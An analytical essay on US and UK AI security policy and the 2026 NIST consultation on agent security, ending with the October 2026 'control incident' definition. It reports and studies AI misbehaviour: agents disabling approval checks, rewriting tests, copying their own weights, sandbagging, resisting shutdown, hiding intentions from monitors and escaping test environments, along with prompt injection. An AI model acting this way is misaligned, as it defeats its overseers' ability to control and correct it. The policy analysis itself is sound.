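# Should alignment researchers use security standards to keep misalignment on government agendas?

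## What misalignment and security standards are, and how the two met

AI misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, without an attacker having caused it. Security standards are agreed written rules for protecting computers and the information on them. For a long time the two had little to do with each other, since a small research field studied misalignment while the people who ran corporate and government networks dealt with security standards. They met in the mid-2020s, when companies began to sell AI agents, which are AI models connected to software that lets them take actions such as running code or sending messages. Around the same time, governments began to discuss AI risk mostly in terms of security. Some alignment researchers now work on getting misalignment written into security documents, though it is not obvious that they should.

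### Misalignment, hijacking and ordinary error

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes widely used and mostly voluntary security guidance. Its *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from February 2026, lists managing emails and calendars among the everyday uses of agents. Suppose someone tells an email agent to get the unread messages down to zero by Friday and to ask before deleting anything.

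The agent might misread a date and file a current invoice under last year. This is ordinary error, because the agent was doing what the owner wanted but did it badly. Or a message might contain hidden text ordering the agent to forward the owner's bank statements to a stranger, and the agent might comply. This is hijacking, which FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices* explains as an attack in which the agent takes in data containing malicious instructions. Or, with no attack and no mistake, the agent might work out that deleting messages is quicker than sorting them, switch off the setting that requires the owner's approval, and empty the inbox, leaving no unread messages. This is a small, domestic example of misalignment.

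Imagining a more capable agent helps separate error from misalignment, because such an agent would misread fewer dates but be better at finding the setting. This is why alignment researchers worry more about misalignment as models improve, and why they connect it to loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. An emptied inbox is far from loss of control, but the agent did treat a human check as an obstacle to its task.

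In practice, these categories are harder to tell apart. The owner sees only that the setting changed and the mail has gone. The cause could be a hidden instruction, a bug, or the agent's own reasoning, and the log may not show which. Misalignment is a claim about causes, but auditors mostly observe effects, which will make rules about it hard to write.

### What security protects

Computer security traditionally protects three properties of information and systems: confidentiality (only the right people can read it), integrity (nobody alters it improperly) and availability (it is there when people need it). US law defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that endangers one of these properties "without lawful authority", or that violates, or imminently threatens to violate, the law, security policies or rules of acceptable use. The definition appears in a footnote to *Key Practices for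 Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

The definition is based on the idea of an outsider who wants something valuable on the inside. Defenders therefore check who is asking and whether that party has permission. The email agent passes both checks, because the owner gave it the password and deleting messages is part of its job. A control that separates authorised parties from unauthorised ones would not flag it.

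The incident still fits, with some effort, because the deleted mail is no longer available and the agent broke an instruction, which might count as breaking a policy. Other cases fit worse, because an agent that makes an unwanted purchase, or writes to somebody the owner had decided not to contact, may leave every file untouched. NIST, NSA and CISA acknowledge the difficulty in the same footnote, which describes the AI system as the source of such an incident, whereas an information system is the target of a cyberattack.

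Misalignment resembles the insider threat in security, where an employee misuses valid access. The standard remedy is least privilege, which means granting only the access a task needs. This works fairly well for AI agents too, but it is not a complete solution, because an agent with enough access to be useful generally has enough to do damage. Defences against insiders also rely on employees' salaries, reputations and fear of prosecution, and it is hard to see what would serve the same purpose for software.

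### Who writes the documents

Standards bodies work in quite different ways. Government agencies such as NIST consult the public and then publish guidance written by their own staff. NIST holds meetings and listening sessions, and it issues requests for information, which are formal calls for comment before drafting begins (its AI centre issued one on agent security in January 2026). Anyone may reply to these requests, and the agency can adopt a suggestion, reword it or leave it out.

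Formal standards organisations, of which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is the best known, work by consensus. ISO's members are national standards bodies, which send experts to committees and vote on drafts. To get a paragraph into a standard, someone has to join a national committee, attend for years, and persuade people from other countries and from companies with products to protect. The result is a text that few participants strongly oppose.

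Industry projects also publish threat taxonomies, which are structured lists of the ways a kind of system can be attacked or fail. One example is the Top Ten for web applications, which is well established in software security. It is published by volunteers at OWASP (Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a non-profit that has also published a similar list for applications built on language models since 2023. Projects like this move quickly but have no legal authority. They have influence because security engineers use the lists at work and vendors sell tools based on them.

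Wording adopted in one of these venues also has a fair chance of appearing in another, because the stated aims of the initiative NIST announced in February 2026 are industry-led agent standards and American leadership in the international bodies.

### From a comment to a requirement

No document about AI agents has yet gone from public comment to legal force, but an older security document has. NIST's Special Publication 800-171 sets out how companies should protect sensitive government information on their own computers. NIST released a draft for public comment in November 2014, revised it, took comments again and published the final text in June 2015. Private companies did not have to follow it until the Defense Department wrote it into its contracts and gave suppliers until the end of 2017 to comply. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that contractors were not applying the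 controls consistently. In November 2025 the department began writing formal assessments into new contracts.

That process took eleven years from first draft to audit, and NIST never required anyone to comment or to follow the finished guidance. Following it was voluntary until a large customer made it a condition of payment. A legislature can also make a document binding by citing it in a statute, and an auditor can do something similar by using its items as audit questions. These later users generally take the text as written. This makes commenting early attractive to alignment researchers, because a paragraph is still easy to change and others may copy it for a decade, though they will copy bad wording too.

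The documents that concern AI agents are near the start of this path. On 14 May 2026 more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on managing AI incidents, and in November the agency announced the resulting report in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and "unintended actions". It lists an update to Special Publication 800-61, NIST's general guide to responding to computer security incidents, as future work. The next steps for such an update are usually a draft and a comment period. According to NIST, a different draft, on measuring how much AI help improves what people can do, is open for comment until 22 February 2027. NIST's AI centre has also agreed with the General Services Administration, the federal government's buying agency, to support the evaluation of AI systems during procurement.

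The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is further along because it has been published. It sets out ten voluntary practices for preventing, detecting and reporting incidents in which agents do not act as intended. The practices are mainly for the fairly small set of organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

### How alignment researchers came to standards

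The idea is older than AI agents. In 2019 the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, published Peter Cihon's report *Standards for AI Governance*. It said that people who studied AI policy looked at national strategies and company policies but neglected international standards, which can influence governments, international institutions and companies at once. The report argued that standards could build trust between competing laboratories, let them share information about threats without fueling a race, and keep attention on safety, and that existing institutions would then spread and enforce them. ISO and IEEE, an engineers' association that also writes standards, had already begun work on AI, but the leading AI developers were "notably absent". The report urged "concerned researchers" to consider taking part.

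This argument was about coordination. The danger was a race between laboratories or countries, and standards were meant to set ground rules for all of them. Today's strategy uses standards for a narrower, more defensive purpose, to keep governments from losing sight of misalignment. The change is easier to understand given what happened to the public bodies that were supposed to be looking at misalignment.

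Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed Britain's the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists the institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of them harms committed by people. Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, in a statement published as the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and said that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people using them. Misalignment therefore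 remained part of British policy, though this was not clear from the press release alone.

The American change was blunter. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute, which sits inside NIST, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The heading of the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", the trade news site CIO Dive reported. Security nevertheless became the centre's main job. The centre has since been renamed again, and its NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives its mandate as evaluating "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".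 The mandate mentions covert malicious behaviour only in AI systems made by America's adversaries.

That mandate does not name misalignment. The word "demonstrable" still leaves room for it, because tests can demonstrate misaligned behavior, such as an agent switching off its own monitoring. An executive order published in the Federal Register (2026) on 5 June leaves less room. Its stated policy is to harden government and private systems against "external threats", and a misaligned agent is usually inside the system, where its owner put it.

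The centre's newer name comes from Executive Order 14434, which Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026 and the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that Trump had suggested the name at the United Nations a week earlier, saying that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and had then polled his social media followers. The new term keeps the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, so it does not imply superhuman ability. Stanciuc adds that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. By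 the time of the October guidance, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their old wording until somebody formally amends them. Web pages had no such protection, and NIST's *Super intelligence* page, which dates from 2017, shows a modification date of 30 September, the day after the order. Wiley Rein also sees possible trouble if federal terms diverge from those in international standards, state laws and company compliance programmes. The change of label is a mild test of whether official text lasts, since nobody was trying to remove the substance, but it suggests that wording lasts longer where changing it takes a formal procedure.

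The argument for the strategy is roughly that "safety" has become a politically vulnerable word, and a minister can quickly rename an institute. Security is more widely accepted, and both a Labour government in Britain and a Republican one in the United States have put it at the centre of their AI institutes' work. On this reasoning, people who care about misalignment should put it into the documents that security officials write and keep using, in terms those officials already accept.

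The strategy depends on the testable claim that effort put into security standards keeps misalignment on government agendas better than the same effort put elsewhere. This is hard to establish because it requires a comparison with alternatives such as briefing legislators, warning the public, or doing technical research that shows officials a misaligned model in action. Finding a paragraph about unintended agent behaviour in an official document does not establish the claim, because the paragraph might be there because of a researcher's comment, or officials might have written it anyway after an agent did something alarming. Even a paragraph that stays for ten years does little to keep misalignment on the agenda if the people applying it come to read it as being about bugs.

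## The 2026 US consultation on agent security

On 8 January 2026 CAISI, the AI centre inside NIST, asked the public how to make AI agents secure, with replies due by 9 March. Officials published their description of the problem before any comments arrived. Alignment researchers then tried to influence what came next, competing with several hundred other commenters. The order of events helps in judging the strategy because it rules out some explanations, though it cannot show how much the comments mattered.

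### What CAISI asked about

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a four-page notice in the Federal Register, sets aside the weaknesses that agents share with other software, such as faulty login checks, and focuses on risks that come from having a machine-learning model inside the system. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) grouped these risks by their source.

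An attacker can compromise an agent by corrupting the data used to train its model (data poisoning) or by hiding instructions in something the agent reads (indirect prompt injection). The model may also contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that somebody deliberately built in and that a particular trigger sets off. Security problems can arise without an attacker too. CAISI writes that "uncompromised models may nonetheless pose a threat to confidentiality, availability, or integrity", and gives as examples models that "exhibit specification gaming or otherwise pursue misaligned objectives". Specification gaming means following the letter of an instruction in a way that defeats its purpose, as the email agent did when it emptied the inbox.

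The notice mentions misaligned objectives, which is notable because the administration had taken the word "safety" out of the centre's name seven months earlier. But the word "misaligned" occurs only once, in the background section. The summary at the top mentions hijacking and backdoors but no danger from a model that nobody has tampered with. None of the 24 lettered questions mentions misalignment. They cover "security threats, risks, or vulnerabilities", and CAISI's example of a control built into the model was resistance to prompt injection. The questions were broad enough for a commenter to raise misalignment (one was about where existing cybersecurity practice might not suit agents), but anyone who skipped the background would have had little reason to think of it.

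CAISI also limited the consultation to agents whose actions leave lasting changes outside the agent system. It did not want general comments about chatbots, or about people using agents for cyberattacks. CAISI mentioned catastrophe once in the notice, in connection with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons "or other analogous threats". A reader could stretch that last phrase to include loss of control, but nothing else in the notice supports that reading.

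The wording varied even within the agency. Four days later, NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* described the same risk as damage that a model might do to security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs", without mentioning the three properties or defining "security".

### What the three properties let in and leave out

The formal text requires that nobody has compromised the model and that its behaviour threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability. Misalignment is about a system's aims, which neither condition concerns. Aims appear only in the bracketed examples, so CAISI's category partly overlaps with misalignment.

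The overlap is large and includes the email agent's deletions. A coding agent that rewrites the tests when it cannot fix the program damages integrity by tampering with the code it was meant to repair. An agent that copies passwords, or copies its own model to another server, breaches confidentiality. Most behaviour that alarms alignment researchers is of this sort, because an AI system trying to escape human control would probably have to interfere with computers. The restriction therefore excludes less than it might seem to.

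The category mainly leaves out harm that passes through people or through actions the agent has permission to take. An agent may leave every file correct and in place while misleading its owner about how well a plan is going, or while asking for and receiving a little more access each week, with a plausible reason each time. A model that deliberately does badly on a safety test changes nothing outside the test, although somebody could argue, with some strain, that it damages the integrity of the results. The hardest case is a model with misaligned aims that it has not yet acted on. Researchers most want to find this model, but a category built on threats to data gives an auditor nothing to examine until the model acts.

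CAISI's two conditions also cover many failures that are not misalignment. An agent that misreads a date and deletes the wrong folder meets both, because nobody attacked it and the folder is gone. A commenter could answer this part of the request in full by writing about ordinary errors, and one group did.

### Who put misalignment in the notice

CAISI published the words before it received the public comments, so the comments cannot be their source. The words might have come from CAISI's staff, earlier NIST documents, or outside researchers who had talked to officials before January.

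NIST had earlier text on misalignment to draw on, which Anthropic (2026), the company that develops the Claude models, described in its comment after searching NIST's publications. In April 2024, 21 months before the agent request, NIST issued a draft guide to the risks of generative AI. It listed "misalignment or mis-specification of goals" as a risk, along with deceptive behaviour by AI systems. The final version, in July 2024, included neither, and the same heading now covered problems such as over-reliance on AI and emotional attachment to it.

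That history does not fit the usual fear about changes of government, because NIST removed the passage half a year before Donald Trump returned to office, when agencies normally revise a draft in response to comments. The reason for the removal is unclear. A commenter may have objected, or an editor may have decided that the topic belonged elsewhere. Either way, a consultation can lead an agency to remove misalignment from a document as well as to add it.

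The notice lists Peter Cihon, a senior adviser at CAISI, as its contact. A Peter Cihon also wrote *Standards for AI Governance*, the 2019 report that urged concerned researchers to take part in standards work. The name is uncommon and the subject is the same, so they are very probably the same person, but the notice has no biography to confirm it. If so, someone who had argued for governing AI through standards was working seven years later in the office that issued the request.

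Cihon may have put misalignment in the notice, but this is a guess that rests on a probable identification. The contact for a notice answers questions about it and need not have drafted it. As the former AI Safety Institute, CAISI also had institutional reasons to think of the subject, and people there who had worked on AI safety would not have needed a public comment to learn about specification gaming. The law that CAISI cited as its authority also gave it grounds to ask about misalignment. Although the centre's name no longer includes "safety", that law covers best practices for AI systems "including their safety and robustness to adversarial attacks".

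If staff knowledge is the right explanation, having people inside the office who already knew the field was the most valuable step in this case, ahead of writing comments, which matters for how researchers spend their time. The gain would also be fragile, because staff leave. But the evidence for this explanation is circumstantial, and informal conversations between officials and researchers would not appear in the docket.

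### What the commenters said about misalignment

The consultation received more than 930 submissions, according to the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a review for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, counted just over 80 as substantive. Only a handful of the submissions discussed misalignment at any length, and they interpreted it in quite different ways.

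The fullest attempt to put misalignment into security language came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from AI. Its *NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026) described a "synthetic insider threat", an agent that has legitimate access and uses it to pursue misaligned objectives. Perimeter checks would let such an agent through, as they would the email agent, and it has no colleagues who might notice it acting strangely. It can accumulate data and credentials through steps that are each permitted. Mallah added that the skill an agent uses to navigate a complicated organisation would also let it work out how the organisation monitors it.

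Companies often hire a red team, a group that plays the attacker, to look for break-ins and forbidden actions. The red team would find nothing wrong with the kind of insider Mallah described, because it does nothing forbidden. To catch one, testers would have to watch the agent for long periods in realistic conditions and look for patterns, such as collecting more access than its tasks need, shaping what its overseers see, or arranging for something to survive a shutdown. They would also have to allow for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Mallah wanted frontier systems tested for deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well only because it detects a test, and considered results invalid if they ignored this possibility.

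The argument avoids the three-properties problem because security officers already accept that an insider can be dangerous before any data has gone missing. The evidence behind it is less settled. Mallah cited tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs, and other experiments in which models copied themselves or deliberately underperformed. These results show that models can do such things in situations researchers have built, but not how often agents do them in an office, which a security officer with a fixed budget would want to know.

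Mallah's requests were partly aimed at the wrong agency. The filing called for mandatory incident reporting, but NIST is not a regulator. Its list of what NIST itself should do first is more modest, containing protocols for shutdown and containment, ways to reverse agents' actions, and authentication between agents. The list omits detecting deceptive alignment, which is second among Mallah's general research priorities. Leaving it out seems a sensible concession, since all the listed measures would also help against a hijacked agent. But it means NIST could grant Mallah's leading requests without accepting anything he wrote about misalignment.

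Apollo Research's *NIST RFI* (2026) briefly describes the comment submitted by Apollo, an organisation that tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Apollo named loss of control as the possible result of scheming. It emphasised AI control, a set of methods for keeping a system safe even if it is misaligned, and especially monitoring, which it considered feasible now. Its most distinctive concern was internal deployment, the use of agents inside AI companies, especially to automate AI research. Few security standards are written for that setting, but CAISI had raised the subject itself by asking in its request how risks differ between internal and external deployment.

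In *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) gave alignment its own heading beside resistance to attack and argued that both are essential. They wrote that alignment failures can produce "compromised agents absent any outside influence", whereas CAISI had called such models uncompromised. The choice of word could matter in practice, because security teams isolate a compromised machine, cancel its credentials and investigate, while a program that misbehaves usually goes to whoever fixes bugs.

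Hayum and colleagues backed this with research findings. They cited Apollo's tests, in which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed deliberate deception in their written reasoning, and a study in which training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave on unrelated subjects. They also warned that training can undermine monitoring. When OpenAI penalised a model for bad intentions that a monitor had found in its reasoning, the model kept misbehaving and learned to hide the intentions. They therefore urged developers to keep models' reasoning readable. The filing is some evidence that the alignment argument can spread beyond alignment organisations, since Hayum and colleagues work on national security.

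Anthropic's filing describes misalignment but mostly avoids the word. Apart from its history of the 2024 draft, it refers to agents that work properly, stay within their permissions and still do harm. In one of its small examples, a user tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person, meaning only the messages that fit both descriptions, and the agent deletes everything that fits either. In another, an agent without email access passes on a message by editing a calendar invitation. In a third, an agent barred from the personnel system works out salaries from budgets, offer letters and public information. Anthropic wrote that "existing frameworks have no category for a failure where nothing malfunctioned".

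These examples show two different problems. The deleted emails resulted from a misunderstanding, which an agent that understood English better would avoid. The calendar message and the salaries are closer to misalignment, because the agent got around a limit that somebody had set, and a more capable agent would do so more often. Grouping them makes the category easier for security officials to accept, but also makes it easier for them to treat the whole category as a problem that clearer instructions would fix.

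The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) never uses the word misalignment. The first of its four listed concerns, "Rogue Action", covers "unintended, harmful, or policy-violating behaviors", which could include misalignment, but the response calls prompt injection a core driver of the risk. A three-page filing signed on behalf of competing companies will tend to contain what all of them can accept, and Anthropic was willing to go further on its own.

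Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) focused on ordinary errors that agents make without an attacker, because its five signatories expected most other responses to cover attacks. They wrote that agents "need not be misaligned to pose a threat". Their evidence was a study of 14 models, released between early 2024 and late 2025, over more than 500 benchmark runs. The models behaved differently when given the same task again, and rewording a task could make them perform worse. Accuracy rose steadily over the period, but reliability rose only slightly. Larger models were sometimes less consistent, apparently because they had more ways of approaching a task.

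The signatories measured consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Their results are good evidence about unreliability, which does threaten security, but they are a poor substitute for tests of misalignment. An agent that switched off its owner's approval setting on every run would score very well on consistency. That behavior would count against it only under the safety measure, which covers breaches of limits set in advance, and only if someone had set that limit.

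The trade associations mainly wanted light rules. CCIA (2026), which represents computer and communications companies, warned that "overly prescriptive or blanket" regulation could hold agents back without making them much more secure. Cybersecurity Dive reported similar views from the software industry group BSA and from TechNet, which represents a broader range of technology companies.

| Submission | On misalignment, or the nearest thing to it | Main requests |
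|---|---|---|
| Mallah, for the Future of Life Institute | An agent can be a "synthetic insider threat" and may behave well only when it detects a test | Tests for deceptive alignment; treating agents as untrusted by default; mandatory incident reporting; reliable shutdown |
| Apollo Research | Agentic systems pose novel threats that could lead to loss of control | A science of scheming; methods that deal with evaluation awareness; time and access for outside evaluators; monitoring; study of internal deployment |
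| Hayum and colleagues, for CNAS | Alignment failures can compromise an agent with no outsider involved | Clear principles for model behaviour; evaluations throughout training; a shared taxonomy of anomalous agent behaviour |
| Anthropic | A working agent can do harm within its permissions | Shared terms for such failures; better measurement; no prescriptive technical mandates |
| Frontier Model Forum | "Rogue Action", attributed largely to prompt injection | Guidance on agents' access to tools; research on resisting prompt injection; agent evaluations |
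| Princeton University | Unreliable agents are a threat even when they are not misaligned | Standard reliability tests; checks on the quality of benchmarks; guidance for each setting |
| BSA, as reported by Cybersecurity Dive | Autonomous and "non-deterministic" behaviour that fixed rules control badly | Research on verifying agents' identity and recording what they may do |
| TechNet, as reported by Cybersecurity Dive | Security challenges from agents' links to tools, data and physical systems | Performance-based guidelines built into existing NIST publications |

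The last column of the table shows more agreement than the middle column suggests. Nearly everyone wanted better evaluation or closer monitoring of agents. They disagreed about what the tests should look for, and whoever writes the test procedures will have to decide that.

### What came of the comments

Wallsten and Oh Lam found that commenters on the docket agreed on prompt injection as the leading threat, and that many thought defences inside the model were not enough. This doubt is supported by research Hayum and colleagues cited, in which attackers who adapted their methods beat 12 published defences more than 90 per cent of the time. Commenters wanted at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model that hidden instructions could not override.

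The most common request was for NIST to extend its existing guidance. Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi and others asked NIST to add agents to existing documents, for example through overlays to the catalogue of security controls for federal systems, rather than create a separate framework. This is convenient for companies that already follow those documents, but it makes misalignment harder to address. Anthropic reviewed the same documents and found that they assume an outside attacker or a person misusing the system, and an extension will keep that assumption unless somebody changes it.

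The review mentions misalignment in its opening description of the request but in none of its ten main findings. It links to filings from about 70 organisations, but not to those from the Future of Life Institute, Apollo Research and CNAS, which discussed misalignment most directly. This is one think tank's selection, so it is weak evidence of what CAISI's staff read. But a busy official or journalist who relied on the review would not learn about those three filings.

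The balance of comments partly reflects what companies sell. The commenters included identity vendors, cloud platforms and makers of monitoring tools, and firms that sell credentials for agents tend to recommend them. Many of their proposals would still help with misalignment. The commenters repeatedly asked for least privilege, isolation, monitoring and human approval of consequential actions, all of which limit damage regardless of its cause. For example, an agent with no access to the payment system cannot misuse it, whether the agent has been hijacked or is itself misaligned. These protections are worth having, but they do very little to keep misalignment on the agenda, because an official could adopt all of them without ever thinking about it.

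In May 2026, NIST published its own digest of the responses, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026; AI 800-5). Cihon is one of its five authors. Its main conclusions, according to the abstract, are that agents present new threats, that security concerns are holding back adoption, and that cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. The abstract lists guidance on implementation, information sharing and promotion of standards as the roles for government, and mentions neither misalignment nor any alignment group.

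Judging by the abstract alone, CAISI's staff thought in May that barriers to adoption were among the points most worth passing on, but not the subject CAISI had raised unprompted in January. The abstract is only five sentences long and has no room for minority views, so it is weak evidence about the whole report. The most direct sign that CAISI had taken note of comments like those from Mallah or Apollo Research would be a passage in the body that credits a proposal to either of them.

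In February, while the comment period was still open, NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative, which committed to industry-led standards. Some commenters adjusted quickly. Hayum and colleagues addressed several recommendations to the initiative by name, including the one on evaluations to catch misalignment early in training. Anthropic encouraged CAISI to take observer or advisory roles in industry-led bodies such as the Agentic AI Foundation, which houses a protocol that Anthropic created for connecting agents to tools. Mallah noted that the Future of Life Institute already belonged to a working group there. If such bodies take over the detailed drafting, comments to NIST will reach the drafters only indirectly.

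### The comment about incident definitions

The review's main findings do include one proposal relevant to misalignment. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the existing definition of a security incident does not fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. The review lists this under requests for shared infrastructure, alongside benchmarks and vulnerability databases.

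Anthropic's filing supports this. In it, Anthropic applies the legal definition of an incident, which NIST's incident guide SP 800-61 also uses, to its own examples. An agent that uses calendar access its owner granted is arguably not acting "without lawful authority". The agent that worked out the salaries read only documents it had permission to read, so technically it did not breach confidentiality. Each of the guide's seven examples of incidents begins with "an attacker".

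Anthropic's objection is sound but somewhat overstated, because it leaves out that the legal definition also counts breaches of policy. An organisation that bars an agent from the personnel system presumably does not want it to reconstruct the salaries, and could say that the agent broke its policy by doing so. But the policy has to exist, and most organisations have not written rules against routes that nobody foresaw. If an agent is good at finding such routes, existing rules will often not cover what it does. The gap in the definition is therefore narrower than Anthropic claimed, but it will probably widen as agents improve.

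A sceptic might also notice that companies selling agents have some interest in a category of harm in which "nothing malfunctioned", since it sounds like nobody's fault. Anthropic instead asked for shared vocabulary that would let developers and customers describe and compare such failures. It conceded that no definition could settle in advance whether an action was resourceful or unwanted, because that depends on what the user meant and what the action led to.

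This request suited NIST well because it needed no new powers, it could fit into existing documents, and a security officer could see its use without having a view on whether AI systems scheme. In October 2026, seven months after the comments closed, NIST, NSA and CISA introduced the term "control incident" for significant actions by an agent that break its operator's limits and that neither the operator nor an attacker told it to take.

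## The October 2026 US definition of a control incident

CAISSI, the NSA and CISA published their guidance on 16 October 2026. Defenders of the standards strategy would probably cite it first, because it treats harm by an agent nobody has tampered with as a problem in its own right. How much it supports the strategy depends on what the definition covers and why the agencies wrote it.

### What the agencies defined

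NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise policies, controls or security measures. The operator must have imposed these limits to set the task's scope or "to ensure human oversight", and they may be "explicit or implicit". The actions can occur during development, evaluation or ordinary use, and need not affect anyone outside the organisation.

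The agencies count an action as "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" told the agent to take it. In a footnote, they apply this to prompt injections and to models with a deliberately planted backdoor, so actions that result from either do not count as the primary cause of a control incident.

An investigator therefore identifies a control incident largely by elimination. If an agent broke a limit, and neither the operator nor an attacker told it to, the investigator attributes the breach to the agent. The definition doesn't use the word "misalignment", and nobody has to establish what the agent was pursuing. This avoids much of the difficulty of showing misalignment, which is a claim about causes. But the definition also covers honest mistakes. An agent that confuses two servers and wipes the wrong one has gone outside its task without instructions, just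 like an agent that wipes a server to hide something.

The elimination also has a gap, because the agencies mention operators and attackers but not ordinary users. Suppose a customer innocently asks a shop's agent for a refund above the shop's limit, and the agent pays it. The customer is neither the operator nor an attacker, so on a literal reading the agent acted uninstructed, even though the customer asked for the refund.

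A near-miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. For example, the email agent might try to switch off its owner's approval setting but lack permission. The agencies value near-misses because they reveal weak controls, although in this example the control worked. Alignment researchers have a different reason to want near-misses recorded, since an agent that tries and fails has shown the same inclination as one that succeeds.

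In another footnote, the agencies say that the new term and the legal definition of a cybersecurity incident are "not coextensive". An agent can cause both kinds of incident at once, for example by breaking into another company's system. But it can also cause a control incident by moving physical machinery, contacting outsiders or making payments without authority. The unwanted purchase and the unwanted message fit this definition fairly well, though they fitted the older one badly.

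### The five stages and ten practices

The agencies arrange their ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. An organisation prepares by building technical limits around its agents and getting its staff ready to respond. It then monitors for unexpected activity and checks that the monitors work. When an incident occurs, it preserves evidence, shuts the activity down and verifies containment before letting the agent resume. Finally, it coordinates with the people affected, notifies the government and shares information publicly.

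Much of the detailed advice on preparation is ordinary security, such as least privilege, a strict list of permitted network connections, and drills. The agencies link many items to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing security risk. More unusually, they advise organisations to limit communication between agents "to prevent unauthorized coordination" and to assume that agents will often find and exploit badly configured systems. They also advise watching for channels through which someone or something could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or run a model without monitoring. Mallah's filing in March had cited experiments in which models copied themselves, and the agencies address a similar worry through advice on configuring networks.

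The agencies recommend testing these limits with both people and AI systems, but using AI systems only where an action outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, published by the trade news site CyberScoop, interprets the guidance as a caution against relying on AI alone to restrain AI. But Chris Painter, the president of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, told Congress in October that companies monitored models in test environments almost entirely with other AI systems, because people could not review so much data. Johnson adds that the agencies ask senior executives to help decide, after hearing the risks, whether to pause or restart a project.

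According to *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026), the practices are meant especially for unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. Testers often remove safeguards to find out what a model can do, so a capable agent is least restrained during such testing.

### Four cases

The email agent that reads a hidden instruction and forwards its owner's bank statements falls outside the definition, because an adversary directed the action. This exclusion matters little, since the older definition fits an outsider stealing confidential data best. Mixed cases are harder to classify. If the attacker asks only for the statements, and the agent then deletes the sent messages so that the owner will not notice, nobody directed the deletion. An investigator could reasonably record it as a control incident, since the agencies exclude only actions that result from the attack.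 In the first hours, though, nobody may know whether there was a planted instruction, so the organisation would have to respond before classifying the incident.

Suppose a company tells an agent to cut its storage bill, and the agent deletes the backups. The definition probably covers this because of the word "implicit". Even if nobody wrote down that the backups must stay, a company that asks for savings has not agreed to lose them. This partly closes the gap that Anthropic described in March, where an agent finds a harmful route that no written rule forbids. Deleting the backups does save money, but the agencies ask whether the operator directed the action, and this company set only the goal. The argument that it directed the deletion would be stronger if it had told the agent to delete whatever seemed unnecessary.

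The weakness is that the operator is best placed to say, after the event, what its implicit policies were. A company that would rather not report an incident could decide that it never had a policy on backups. The definition would also cover an agent that mistook the backups for useless duplicates, so an entry in an incident log would not show whether the agent had made an honest mistake.

The clearest case is an agent that leaves its test environment to look for the answers. Without being told to, it breaks a control that sets the limits of its task. A laboratory could not dismiss the event by blaming an engineer's mistake, because the agencies list exploiting "a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error" among their examples. The escape would also count if the answers were on the laboratory's own server, because an incident need not affect an outside party. It remains unclear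 whether the escape would be "significant". The agencies ask organisations to set their own criteria and severity scores, and they list severity scoring as an area for future work, so two laboratories could class the same escape differently.

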